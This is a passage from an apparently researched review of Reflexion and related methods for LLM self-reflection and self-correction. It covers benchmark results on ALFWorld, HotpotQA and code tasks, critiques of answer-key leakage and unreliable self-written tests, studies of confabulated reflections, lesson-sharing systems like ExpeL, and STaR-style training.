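The reflection helped because it recorded the lamp's location. The agent could reuse this because ALFWorld puts everything back in the same place at the start of each trial, but it wouldn't help in a different room. The reflection's diagnosis of the first trial was wrong. The agent's actual mistake was to overlook the lamp next to the mug and walk away. It took the mug first again in the second trial, and this did no harm.

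### Naming the step at fault

Reflexion's central assumption is that a model can identify the step that caused a failure from only the trajectory and a signal that the trial failed. Shinn and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the model infers that one action led to the later mistakes, writes down a better action, and takes it when it reaches the same point in the next trial. The model does this credit assignment by reading the trajectory, without going back to try a different action.

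Shinn and colleagues compare a reflection to a gradient because both give a direction for improvement. They list as a disadvantage that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself, and they note that it has no formal guarantee of success, but they expected it to improve as models did. They also suggest that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intentions before it uses a tool, which only works if the reflections are accurate.

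Another transcript in the paper shows a reflection that was wrong. The question, from HotpotQA, asks which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor in the television film *Grown-Ups* is best known for. In the first trial, the agent read the film's cast list but looked up Gorden Kaye, the star of the sitcom, who wasn't on the list, and answered with his role. According to the reflection, the mistake was searching for the wrong title, and the agent should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had already done. The second trial succeeded because the agent looked up Sam Kelly, who was on the cast list.

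Success after a reflection is therefore weak evidence that the reflection was correct. How much the assumption matters also depends on the task and the source of the score, which differed in each experiment.

### ALFWorld: a rule for giving up

ALFWorld signals when the agent has completed a task but never signals failure, so a stuck agent could continue indefinitely. Shinn and colleagues tried two evaluators to end such trials. One was a hand-written rule that failed a trial if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. The other was a language model that judged the trajectory.

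The Reflexion agent completed 130 tasks over 12 trials using the hand-written rule. The paper reports an improvement of 22 percentage points over the baseline of plain restarts. Much of the improvement came between the first and second trials, after which performance rose slowly.

Shinn and colleagues connect this pattern to two ways the notes help. Sometimes an early mistake in a long trajectory is easy to spot afterward, and one note is enough to correct it. In other cases, the room has too many drawers and shelves to search in one trial, so the agent uses its notes to continue the search over several trials. The second use requires hardly any credit assignment, because a list of places already searched is useful even if the agent made no mistake.

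In its failed trials, the baseline agent often acted as if it had an object that it didn't have, an error much like the imaginary lamp on desk 2. Its rate of such errors settled at 22%. Reflexion eliminated almost all of them.

### HotpotQA: checking against the true answer

For HotpotQA, the evaluator reported whether the agent's answer exactly matched the correct one. Shinn and colleagues used 100 questions and let the Reflexion agent retry each one until it had failed three times in a row. They tested ReAct agents, which had to search Wikipedia, and chain-of-thought models, which received the relevant passages and only had to reason about them. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

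| Set-up and model | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, text-davinci-003 | 30 | 55 |
| ReAct, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 | 38 |
| ReAct, GPT-4 | 39 | 51 |
| Passages provided, text-davinci-003 | 60 | 77 |
| Passages provided, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 | 71 |
| Passages provided, GPT-4 | 68 | 80 |

Luck on repeated tries doesn't seem to explain these gains. Shinn and colleagues report that the baselines never solved a question on a later try after failing it on the first, even with some randomness in their output. If 60 failed questions each had a 10% chance of success on the next try, the probability of no successes would be about 0.2%. The models apparently made the same mistakes every time.

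But the verdict gives the agent information. In one example from the paper, the agent had to say whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been in more bands. It answered Doherty, which was wrong. In the next trial it counted seven bands for each musician but still concluded that Craig had been in more, which matched the answer key. When there are only two candidates, learning that one is incorrect reveals the answer, and an agent in ordinary use has no answer key to provide that verdict.

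Exact matching can also reject an answer that is only slightly off. On a question about what profession two writers share, "novelist and screenwriter" failed and "novelist" passed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adjusting an answer's wording or scope, not from better reasoning.

Shinn and colleagues tested whether reflection helps beyond knowing which answer failed. They gave the model the relevant passages and, in one condition, also included its last trajectory in the prompt, which showed it the failed answer. Adding a reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 percentage points. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the written diagnosis helps, though the gain amounts to only eight questions. Their released code can run the model with no memory, the last trajectory, a reflection, or both of these.

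### Code: tests that the model writes itself

HumanEval scores a program by running hidden tests on it. An agent that saw those results while working would have an unfair advantage, so Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests. Reflexion discarded any that weren't valid code and kept at most six for each problem. If the program passed all of them, the agent submitted it. Otherwise, the actor's next prompt contained the program, the test results and one reflection.

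They also used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and versions of both benchmarks translated into the programming language Rust. A fifth set was 40 hard problems from the website LeetCode, all published after GPT-4's pretraining cutoff. The table's figures are percentages, and the last two columns show how reliable the self-written tests were.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed | Correct, among programs that failed |
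|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1 | 40 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16 | 59 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 | 51 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 | – | – |

The gain on LeetCode Hard is three problems. The 11-point gain on HumanEval is about 18 problems, but GPT-4 alone had only one attempt at each problem, so some of that gain may come from Reflexion's extra attempts.

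On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to wrong programs that passed the tests the agent had written. Once a program passes, the loop ends and the agent submits it. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

This explains why Reflexion had little to gain on MBPP, but it doesn't fully explain the loss. If the first program is wrong but passes the tests, Reflexion submits it, just as a single attempt would. To score lower than a single attempt, Reflexion must also turn some correct programs into wrong ones, apart from random variation between runs. It had many chances to do so on MBPP in Python, where 59% of the programs that failed the tests were correct. False passes were just as common on MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion gained 4.5 points.

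The overall effect of one round of repair is

change in accuracy = (wrong programs flagged and fixed) − (right programs flagged and broken)

with each term as a share of all programs. False alarms matter more as models improve, because there are fewer wrong programs to fix and more right ones to break. Shinn and colleagues considered false alarms less harmful than false passes. After a false alarm, the model can reflect, notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone, whereas after a false pass it has no second chance.

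The paper also reports results with parts of the method removed, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of these in one attempt and 68% with Reflexion. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing and introduced errors. With tests but no reflection, it solved 60%, the same as in one attempt. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the agent's changes didn't fix them.

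Shinn and colleagues take this as evidence that trial-and-error debugging without reflection is ineffective on hard problems. That is a strong conclusion from a small test, where 60% and 68% differ by only four problems. The ablation does suggest that reflection helps little, or even does harm, without a reliable way to tell whether anything needs fixing.

### How reliable self-written tests are

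Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, object that Reflexion's code experiments ran the hidden tests on programs before repairing them. If those results decided which programs to repair, a correct program would have been left alone even when it failed a faulty test written by the model. In their own experiments, Chen, Tao and colleagues gave the models only self-written tests until the final scoring.

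Each model wrote ten tests per problem. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were right, but only 59% of its test suites had no wrong ones, and a single wrong expected output can make a correct program fail. GPT-4o solved 92.1% of the problems on its first attempt, so if the flawed suites were spread evenly, about 38% of all its programs would be correct but fail the tests. At most 7.9% would be wrong and fail. The real ratio is probably less extreme, since wrong tests are more likely on hard problems, but Chen and colleagues found that more correct programs than incorrect ones failed the tests on both HumanEval and MBPP.

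They then gave the models the details of each failed test and two rounds to repair their programs. This lowered accuracy on HumanEval for all four models tested, but the same procedure with the benchmark's own tests raised it. The figures for three of the models are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | First attempt | After repair with self-written tests | After repair with the benchmark's tests |
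|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 87.2 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.9 | 73.8 | 84.8 |

The models could repair programs when the tests were right, but they couldn't reliably recognize false alarms, as Shinn and colleagues had hoped they would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.2 points instead of 7.3 when it was told only that its program had failed. A wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong target, while a bare "fail" leaves it freer to leave the program unchanged.

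False alarms should matter less on harder problems, where more programs are wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, telling GPT-4o only whether its programs passed self-written tests raised its score from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds, but the other three models did not improve. Chen and colleagues got small but more consistent gains when they withheld the verdict and instead showed the model how its program's variables changed as it ran. This raised all four models' LiveCodeBench scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

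Coding agents in 2026 still write many tests, but the benefit is hard to detect. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 attempts to fix real software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing tests changed the number of issues solved by at most 13 out of 500, and the difference was not significant for any of the four models tested. The test files contained more statements that print values than assertions that check them, so the agents may have used the tests mainly to observe how the code behaved.

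Self-written tests are riskier when nobody checks the result and later work depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten recent models chains of 20 consecutive requests on real software projects. The models submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected error. As evaluators of finished code, the models judged correctness accurately only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

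Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much a bare "fail" helps when it comes from a reliable source. After an error, they sent some agents a single message saying only that verification had failed. Depending on the model, these agents repaired 28–60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8–30% without the message. With two of the models, they repeated the message after each failed repair, and the share of errors fixed rose from 30% after one round to 54–59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Current models can therefore often find a fault from a reliable "fail" alone, but they still miss many.

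### Where Reflexion made no difference

Shinn and colleagues also report two experiments in which Reflexion didn't help. In one, they gave it 100 shopping requests on WebShop, a simulated store, and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections weren't helpful either. They attribute this to the store's search engine, which requires precise and varied queries. By contrast, an ALFWorld agent can see the available actions in its observations, and Wikipedia searches are more forgiving. The record of a WebShop trial may also lack the necessary evidence, since it doesn't show which query would have found a product that never appeared in the search results.

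Later results on WebShop are less discouraging. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, Reflexion did better than plain retries with two of the three models. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for Qwen2.5-7B of 19.5% with ReAct and 28.8% with Reflexion. It gives no result for plain retries, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the reflections.

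The other null result came from starchat-beta, a weaker model than GPT-4. It solved an average of 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion. The eight runs behind each average varied by only about half a percentage point, so even a small benefit would have been visible. Shinn and colleagues conclude that the ability to specify self-corrections emerges in stronger, larger models.

The HotpotQA results don't fit this conclusion well, since text-davinci-003 gained more from Reflexion than GPT-4 did in both set-ups. The source of the reward may explain this. On HotpotQA, a weak model gets the same accurate verdicts as a strong one. On HumanEval, it has to write its own tests, and a model that struggles to write a correct program probably also struggles to write correct tests for it.

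### Where the benchmarks stand now

The 2023 scores are now of historical interest. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, puts leading models at 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports a best single-model score of 97.4% on the Python part of an extended HumanEval, but only 86.2% on MBPP.

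Researchers now often use the other benchmarks to train small models by reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to a success rate of 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop. Without training, the same model reached 42.7% on ALFWorld with Reflexion. *G-Skill* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.8% on WebShop with a model of 3 billion weights by combining reinforcement learning with stored records of useful actions. HotpotQA is also used for training. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses an exact match with the true answer as the reward, which helps to update the model's weights. Reflexion used the same check to prompt its agent to write a note.

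## Whether written reflections find the real fault

The argument over Reflexion began in 2023 and was first about whether a model can tell that its answer is wrong. By 2026, it was about whether a model that knows it has failed can work out why.

### Revising with and without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that some of the reported gains came from using the correct answers. Reflexion and one other method they named had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once the two matched. Correct answers were therefore never revised, so accuracy could not fall. Without access to the correct answers, the model must decide for itself whether to keep an answer.

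They measured the difference by running the same procedure both ways. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. On HotpotQA, it had to answer from memory, without Wikipedia. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
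|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all six cases, although GPT-3.5 got only one fewer question right out of 100 on HotpotQA. Accuracy probably fell sharply on CommonsenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it toward a different option. More neutral wording reduced accuracy less but still didn't improve it. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonsenseQA.

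The answer key can also make guessing look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a model that rules out each rejected answer and guesses among the rest will fix a quarter of its errors in the first round and half of them within two. Two rounds of guessing would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. The same guessing would have taken GPT-4 to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached.

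Huang and colleagues found another source of false gains in Self-Refine, a method in which a model critiques and rewrites its own output. In one task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of the words, but the feedback prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, compared with the 67.0% originally reported after self-correction. Self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

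### Which Reflexion results survive the objection

Huang and colleagues recommended using outside feedback from sources such as search engines, calculators and the tests supplied with a programming problem. One could therefore defend Reflexion by arguing that it is meant to use feedback from its environment, so removing that feedback tests something else.

The reply works well for ALFWorld, because the simulator reports when a task is complete and the hand-written rule that ended failed trials needed no answer key. A real household agent could often get a similar signal, for example by checking whether the lamp is on.

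The reply that Reflexion uses external feedback is weak for HotpotQA, where that feedback came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. The reply partly holds for code, because running a program produces real evidence, but the model wrote the tests that decided what counted as a failure. When Shinn and colleagues removed those tests, reflection lowered accuracy, much as Huang and colleagues would have predicted. The reply also can't cover every use of Reflexion, because Shinn and colleagues list "internally simulated" feedback as a possible source.

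Later reviews mostly agreed with Huang and colleagues on the need for feedback. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works in tasks with reliable external feedback, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also enable it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) is more positive and reports that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, but of the methods it compared, some use external feedback and some use fine-tuning.

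### Removing the hint in the question

Even without an answer key, asking a model to try again hints that its answer was wrong. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) removed this hint by testing reflection in a single round. GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to each question and a critique of each answer. It then read all four answers and critiques and gave a final answer. A control left out the critiques.

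Reflection helped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. It raised a measure of similarity to the reference answers to 72.8, compared with 66.8 for a single answer and 60.7 for the control. On HotpotQA, hand-judged accuracy fell to 76.2% with reflection, compared with 80.3% for a single answer and 80.8% for the control. The share of exact matches with the reference fell much further, from 50.5% to 37.0%. Reflection therefore seems to have reworded many answers that were still correct, and these would count as failures under the exact matching that Reflexion used.

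Li and colleagues then looked at which HotpotQA questions benefited from reflection. To get more wrong answers to study, they paired some questions with answers to slightly altered versions of those questions. Reflection helped when few of the ten candidate answers were correct and hurt when many were. As with program repair, a model that is usually wrong has fewer right answers that reflection could make wrong. The turning point was at about 20% correct for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones.

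In practice, it is hard to know how often the model is right without the answer key. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate this, with poor results. They suggest instead checking whether the sampled answers agree, and having the model reflect only when they don't.

### Failing again in the same way

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied what happens after a model learns that it has failed. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' items had to work the same way without copying existing ones.

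Three other model instances judged each item, and it failed if any of them objected. The original model then explained its failures and wrote itself advice as keywords, an explanation or instructions. It tried again with each kind of advice, and also with none. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%.

Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as before. The models had failed 197 of 256 items at first, so if each was retried four times, there were 788 second attempts in total. About 28% of these would have passed, and 61% would have repeated the original type of failure.

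Some repetition is expected because a few types of failure were very common. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a repetition rate of 75%, but they shuffled failures among all the models to get that figure. If one model tends to copy existing items and another tends to make the arithmetic too hard, each will repeat its own weakness more often than the shuffled data predict, with or without reflection.

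When a second attempt also failed, the error was the same type as the first 89% of the time after a plain retry and 84–85% of the time after written advice, a difference too small to be reliable. Plain retries recovered about as many items as advice in the form of keywords or instructions. Explanations recovered somewhat more, but the advantage was not significant for six of the eight models. Most of the improvement seems to have come from having another try.

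A model can state a rule and still break it. For example, in a version of the task that allowed existing trick questions from outside the test, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads, reasoning that it was widely known and not part of the test. But the riddle is one of the test's standard items. On the second attempt, the model gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

### People improve on a second look

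Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had people and models follow the same two-step procedure. Participants answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it without being told whether it was right. In one task, MalAlgoQA, they saw a math question with a chosen answer, which could be wrong, and picked which of four explanations fit that answer.

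The people, non-expert crowdworkers, improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on this task. Five models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. On a second task, rating the sentiment of movie reviews from 1 to 10, the people's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, but all five models got worse. Part of the models' loss came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the models to agree or disagree. With a neutral prompt, they changed fewer ratings and lost less accuracy.

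Tao and colleagues also compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch. On a set of questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without it (p = 0.002), which contradicts their statement that revision never did significantly better.

They argue that rereading an answer can't reduce a model's uncertainty without outside information. That can't be the whole explanation, since the people had no signal about correctness either. A second look also allows more computation, which may be enough to catch an arithmetic error.

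Tao and colleagues' most useful experiment for judging Reflexion separates detecting an error from fixing it. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent. The researchers then told the models whether each answer was correct. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o was at chance with 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only about 17%. The models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, so for the weaker ones, the main benefit of the feedback was to stop them from changing correct answers.

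The newest models in the study did not improve when they revised their answers unaided. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% on MalAlgoQA, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Recent models can do more with a reliable verdict, as Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents did when told only that verification had failed. But those agents could also look for the fault by running code and inspecting the project, which a model rereading a multiple-choice answer cannot do.

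### Reflections about the wrong object

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined the text of the reflections. They describe a failure they call memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it, even though every new trial begins with the correct task description. Most of their evidence comes from old logs in Reflexion's public code repository, which they identify as runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

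To find agents that had stopped learning, they measured how often reflections repeated earlier ones:

repetition rate = near-copies of an earlier reflection / (number of reflections − 1)

Two reflections count as near-copies if a text-comparison program rates their similarity at 0.85 or higher. Dixit and colleagues call an environment "frozen" if its repetition rate is at least 0.5. The term refers to the agent's notes about the environment, which have stopped changing. Of the 134 ALFWorld environments in the logs, 50 needed at least one reflection, and 16 of these (32%) were frozen.

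The frozen environments took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the repetition rate was closely correlated with the number of trials (r = 0.81). Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because an agent can't repeat itself until its second reflection, and each failure after that gives it another chance to do so.

Dixit and colleagues then checked whether each reflection named the object the task was about. In the 16 frozen environments, none of the 121 reflections did. In one environment, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

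Naming the object is an easy test. The reflection about the mug and the desk lamp in Shinn and colleagues' paper would have passed, even though it blamed the wrong mistake. The score of 0 out of 121 is hard to interpret because of other results in the same study, even though it looks like a complete failure on such an easy test.

### Did memory cause the failures?

According to the text, the original agent solved none of the 16 frozen runs within ten trials, and the results table gives a total of 0 out of 16. But the table also lists how many trials each run took to solve, and 12 of the 16 numbers are below ten.

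The numbers add up to 121, which is the number of reflections. Since each failed trial produces one reflection, an environment with two reflections in a 15-trial run was almost certainly solved on the third trial. The original agent most likely solved at least 12 of the 16 within ten trials, and the total of 0 is probably a mistake.

Dixit and colleagues tested whether memory was to blame by rerunning the 16 environments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and wiping its memory before every trial. The agent solved two of them in one trial each, compared with seven and eight trials in the original logs. It did not solve the other 14 within ten trials. Dixit and colleagues concluded that memory had harmed the agent in two environments and that the other 14 were too hard for it with or without memory.

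However, if the original agent did solve 12 environments within ten trials, it could solve ten of the 14 "too hard" ones when it had memory. Either memory helped in those ten, or the new runs differed from the old ones in some other way. The model may be one difference, since Shinn and colleagues' paper names GPT-3 as the model for ALFWorld.

The evidence of harm in the other two environments is also weak. If the new agent succeeded on its first trial, wiping the memory made no difference, because Reflexion's memory is empty on the first trial too. Memory could still explain why the original agent kept failing after its first trial. Testing this would require running both versions repeatedly. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that two environments are a small sample.

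The apparent successes also cast doubt on the finding about objects, because an agent whose notes are about a tomato shouldn't often succeed at a task involving a mug. The agent may have ignored its notes and followed the task description. But Dixit and colleagues took each target object from the name of a game file, and if they matched some logs to the wrong files, the notes would appear to describe the wrong task. They don't report a check that would rule this out.

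### Does more specific feedback help?

Dixit and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail feedback causes confabulation, because a model that isn't told which step failed makes up a plausible explanation. They compared four benchmarks to support this.

| Benchmark | Feedback | Counted as frozen | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | Repeated reflections |
| WebShop | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | Repeated reflections |
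| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) | Questions never answered correctly in seven trials |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) | Repeated reflections |

The average repetition rate reported for HotpotQA, 0.059, doesn't belong in this comparison because it counts unsolved questions. The text wrongly presents it as the rate at which the agent corrected its answers, and compares it with repetition rates of 0.64 for ALFWorld and 0.83 for WebShop as if they were correction rates too.

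The remaining three benchmarks give the hypothesis some support, but there are so few cases that the gap between ALFWorld and HumanEval could easily be due to chance. ALFWorld and WebShop have the same type of feedback but differ by 50 percentage points, so the task clearly matters as well. On WebShop, 56% of the reflections in frozen runs described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the item did not meet.

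The proposed fix uses a parser to supply the missing detail. The parser searches the failed trajectory for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating. The model then gets these actions in its reflection prompt and has to explain each one. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 environments within ten trials, compared with 2 when it had no memory and 2 with a different prompt that had the model quote the failed step and explain its cause.

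The jump to 86% doesn't clearly show that the parser helped, because the new prompt also repeats the task description and includes an instruction to name exact objects. Those additions could raise the figure even if the parser found nothing useful. The third environment that the agent solved is better evidence. The agent had kept returning to the wrong location there, and the listed failures seem to have prompted it to look for another lamp.

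A similar fix for code gave the model the failing test and the error message. All 18 reflections then named the type of error, but the model still solved two of the four problems, gaining one and losing one. Dixit and colleagues report that average repetition fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the model solved two problems on the first trial and needed no reflections for them. On the two problems where it wrote reflections, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00, so the model can evidently name an error repeatedly without finding its cause.

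GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, did not have the wrong-object problem even with standard Reflexion. It named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the frozen environments, but it solved only 2 of the 16 and had a repetition rate of 0.53. It also made new mistakes, such as writing reflections as numbered plans and then copying lines from the plans as if they were commands. In one environment, every command failed for nine trials in a row.

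GPT-4o-mini is an old model by late 2026. Bai and colleagues compared retries using newer models, but the success rates can't show whether the notes were accurate.

### One false lesson in every prompt

A false reflection in Reflexion can at worst waste the remaining trials of one task. It can do much more damage in systems that share lessons across tasks, such as *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which builds on Reflexion.

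ExpeL uses Reflexion to attempt a set of training tasks, and saves the failures and successes. A language model then builds a list of general rules by comparing a failed and a successful trajectory from the same task, or by looking for common patterns in successes from different tasks. It can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. Each new rule starts with a count of two. An edit or an upvote adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and ExpeL deletes the rule if its count reaches zero.

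ExpeL gets only one attempt at each new task. Its prompt contains the entire list of rules and successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that ExpeL outperformed strong baselines in three domains, so shared lessons can be useful overall.

Comparing a failure with a success should also make the fault easier to identify, because ExpeL's model is given an attempt that worked, while a Reflexion agent has to infer what would have worked. But two trajectories usually differ in many steps, and the model may still pick a difference that didn't affect the result.

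The votes offer limited protection against such mistakes. ExpeL prompts the model to upvote a rule that is strongly relevant to the task and to downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another rule. Neither vote requires evidence that following the rule improves results. In the published set-up, ExpeL also finishes its list of rules before starting the new tasks, so failures on those tasks don't lead to downvotes.

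If a false rule lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 75%, the agent fails 50 more tasks out of 1,000, but no one can tell from any single failure that the rule caused it. Dixit and colleagues make a similar argument about ExpeL, but they didn't test it.

Systems that keep learning while in use can also hold on to a false lesson because they stop testing it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain request to an online service always fails, so it stops making the request and never sees it succeed. Du also warns that a lesson that is true in one setting may be false in another. Such errors can accumulate. *From Storage to Experience* cites evidence that agents get worse when their memory grows without restriction, because mistakes in it spread to later learning.

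### Requiring evidence for each lesson

One proposed safeguard, which Du calls reflection grounding, is to make the agent cite specific trials for every lesson it stores. For example, the agent could record that a service is unreliable only if it cited three actual failures. A person could then check whether those failures support the lesson.

ExpeL prompts the model not to mention the trials in its rules, so that the rules will apply generally. A system could keep the rules general and store their links to the trials separately.

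If reflections cited the trials they describe, a reader could catch one that discusses a tomato when the task was about a mug, because the cited trial would begin with the correct task. Citations would be less useful for catching a mistaken cause. The agent that overlooked the desk lamp could have cited its real trial, in which it did look for the mug first, as evidence that the order was the problem. Du notes that the cited cases may also be unrepresentative, as when an agent cites three failures and leaves out thirty successes.

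Du also lists other checks, including confidence scores, comparison with other stored lessons, and expiry dates, and considers all of them underdeveloped. An expiry date would help with the unreliable service, because the agent would eventually try the request again. A more direct check is to run some tasks with and without a lesson and compare the results. This measures whether the lesson helps, even if its explanation is wrong, but it requires extra trials for every lesson tested.

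Links to the original trials also make mistakes easier to undo. If an evaluator turns out to have been faulty, an agent without these links can delete the affected trials but can't tell which of its rules came from them. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on checking, correcting or removing it. They describe rollback, which restores an earlier state after a bad update, as the rarest capability.

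## From keeping only successes to learning from failures as well

STaR makes one attempt at each question, trains only on the attempts that reach the right answer, and needs an answer key to identify them. Later methods changed each of these features. The most important change was letting failed attempts affect the weights too, as DeepSeek did when training its reasoning models.

### More attempts at each question

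Singh and colleagues kept STaR's filter but sampled many solutions to each problem. Their method, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximization, a statistical technique with two alternating steps. In the expectation step, the model writes 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 programs for each task in APPS, a set of coding exercises. The method then checks the solutions against an answer key, or the programs against tests, and discards the wrong ones. In the maximization step, the original model trains on the rest. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem, because easy problems would otherwise have dominated the training data.

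Accuracy on the MATH test problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for PaLM 2-S and by 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. The model's own solutions also made better training data than solutions written by people, even when Singh and colleagues compared the two on the same 5,000 or so problems, with one solution per problem. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

Repeating the cycle helped on MATH. Three rounds brought PaLM 2-L to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, test performance fell in the second round. Performance on the training problems kept rising, so the model was probably overfitting.

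Sampling more solutions has largely replaced rationalization. Koh and colleagues name five successors to STaR, including ReST-EM, that sample several solutions and never show the model the answer. But if a model solves a problem only once in 32 tries, these methods discard the 31 failed solutions.

### A verifier trained on the failures

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used the discarded solutions to train a second model. The first model, the generator, learns from correct solutions as in STaR, with 16 samples per problem in each of three rounds. The second, the verifier, learns from pairs that contain a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Its training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

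loss = −log σ( s(correct) − s(incorrect) ), where s(y) = β · log[ V(y | x) / G(y | x) ]

Here V is the verifier's probability for solution *y* to problem *x*, G is the probability under a fixed reference model, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how closely the verifier stays to the reference model. Training widens the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions. For a new problem, the generator writes many candidates and the verifier picks the one it gives the highest probability.

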